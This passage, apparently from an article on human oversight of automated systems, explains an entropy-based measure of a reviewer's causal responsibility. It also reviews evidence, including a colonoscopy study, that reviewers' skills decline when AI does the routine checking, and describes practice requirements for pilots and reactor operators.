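Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a way to measure that influence in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020). They used entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for an outcome that is certain. The person's causal responsibility is

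responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of the final action, and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains once we know the automation's output. If the person always follows the automation, we can predict the action exactly from its output, so no entropy remains and the responsibility is 0. The responsibility is 1 if knowing the output doesn't help us predict what the person will do.

The next table applies this to people who optimally combine their own judgement with a yes-or-no detector. Half of the cases are events, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the person and the detector make independent errors.

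| Person's d′ | Detector's d′ | Cases in which the person should overrule the detector | Person's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The person in the last row is right 69% of the time when working alone, compared with 93% for the detector. The person's own evidence is strong enough to outweigh the detector's in only about one in 500 cases. However carefully this person examines each case, the best decision is almost always to agree with the detector, so the detector determines nearly every outcome.

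Douer and Meyer later compared the measure with people's behaviour in two laboratory experiments. The measure predicted fairly well how much people influenced the outcome and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They overruled the aid too often and so had more influence than they should have.

The measure describes influence, whether good or bad, so someone who ignored the detector and tossed a coin would score 1. It also averages over all cases, so a reviewer with a score of 0.02 could still prevent a rare disaster. It does not determine who is morally or legally responsible, since an employer may reasonably expect a reviewer to read each case. But an organisation that blames a reviewer with a low score for every error punishes someone who had little power to prevent most of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare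 Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Reviewers can contribute even less if they lose skill while the AI does most of the work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a colonoscopy's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

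In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The doctors then used it in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after.

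| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided examinations is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Doctors who had got used to the AI's prompts may have searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

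The last row is another reason for caution, because doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although such AI usually raises detection. The patients or the working conditions had probably changed, or the doctors had become worse at searching, even with help. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so a change in habits or effort seems at least as likely. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to work with AI for several months and then testing all the doctors without it on the same recorded examinations.

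*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why an organisation might let its staff's checking skills decline even if it foresees the loss. The better an automated checker is, the less a skilled person adds while it is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In the paper's numerical example, an organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker is working, but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with the weakest checker finds 86.8% while it is working and 75% when it first fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and do not describe any real workplace.

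Some industries require people to keep practising. Gan and Gan report that American airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can return to the job. The AI Act requires competent overseers but does not specify how they should stay competent when an AI does the routine work.
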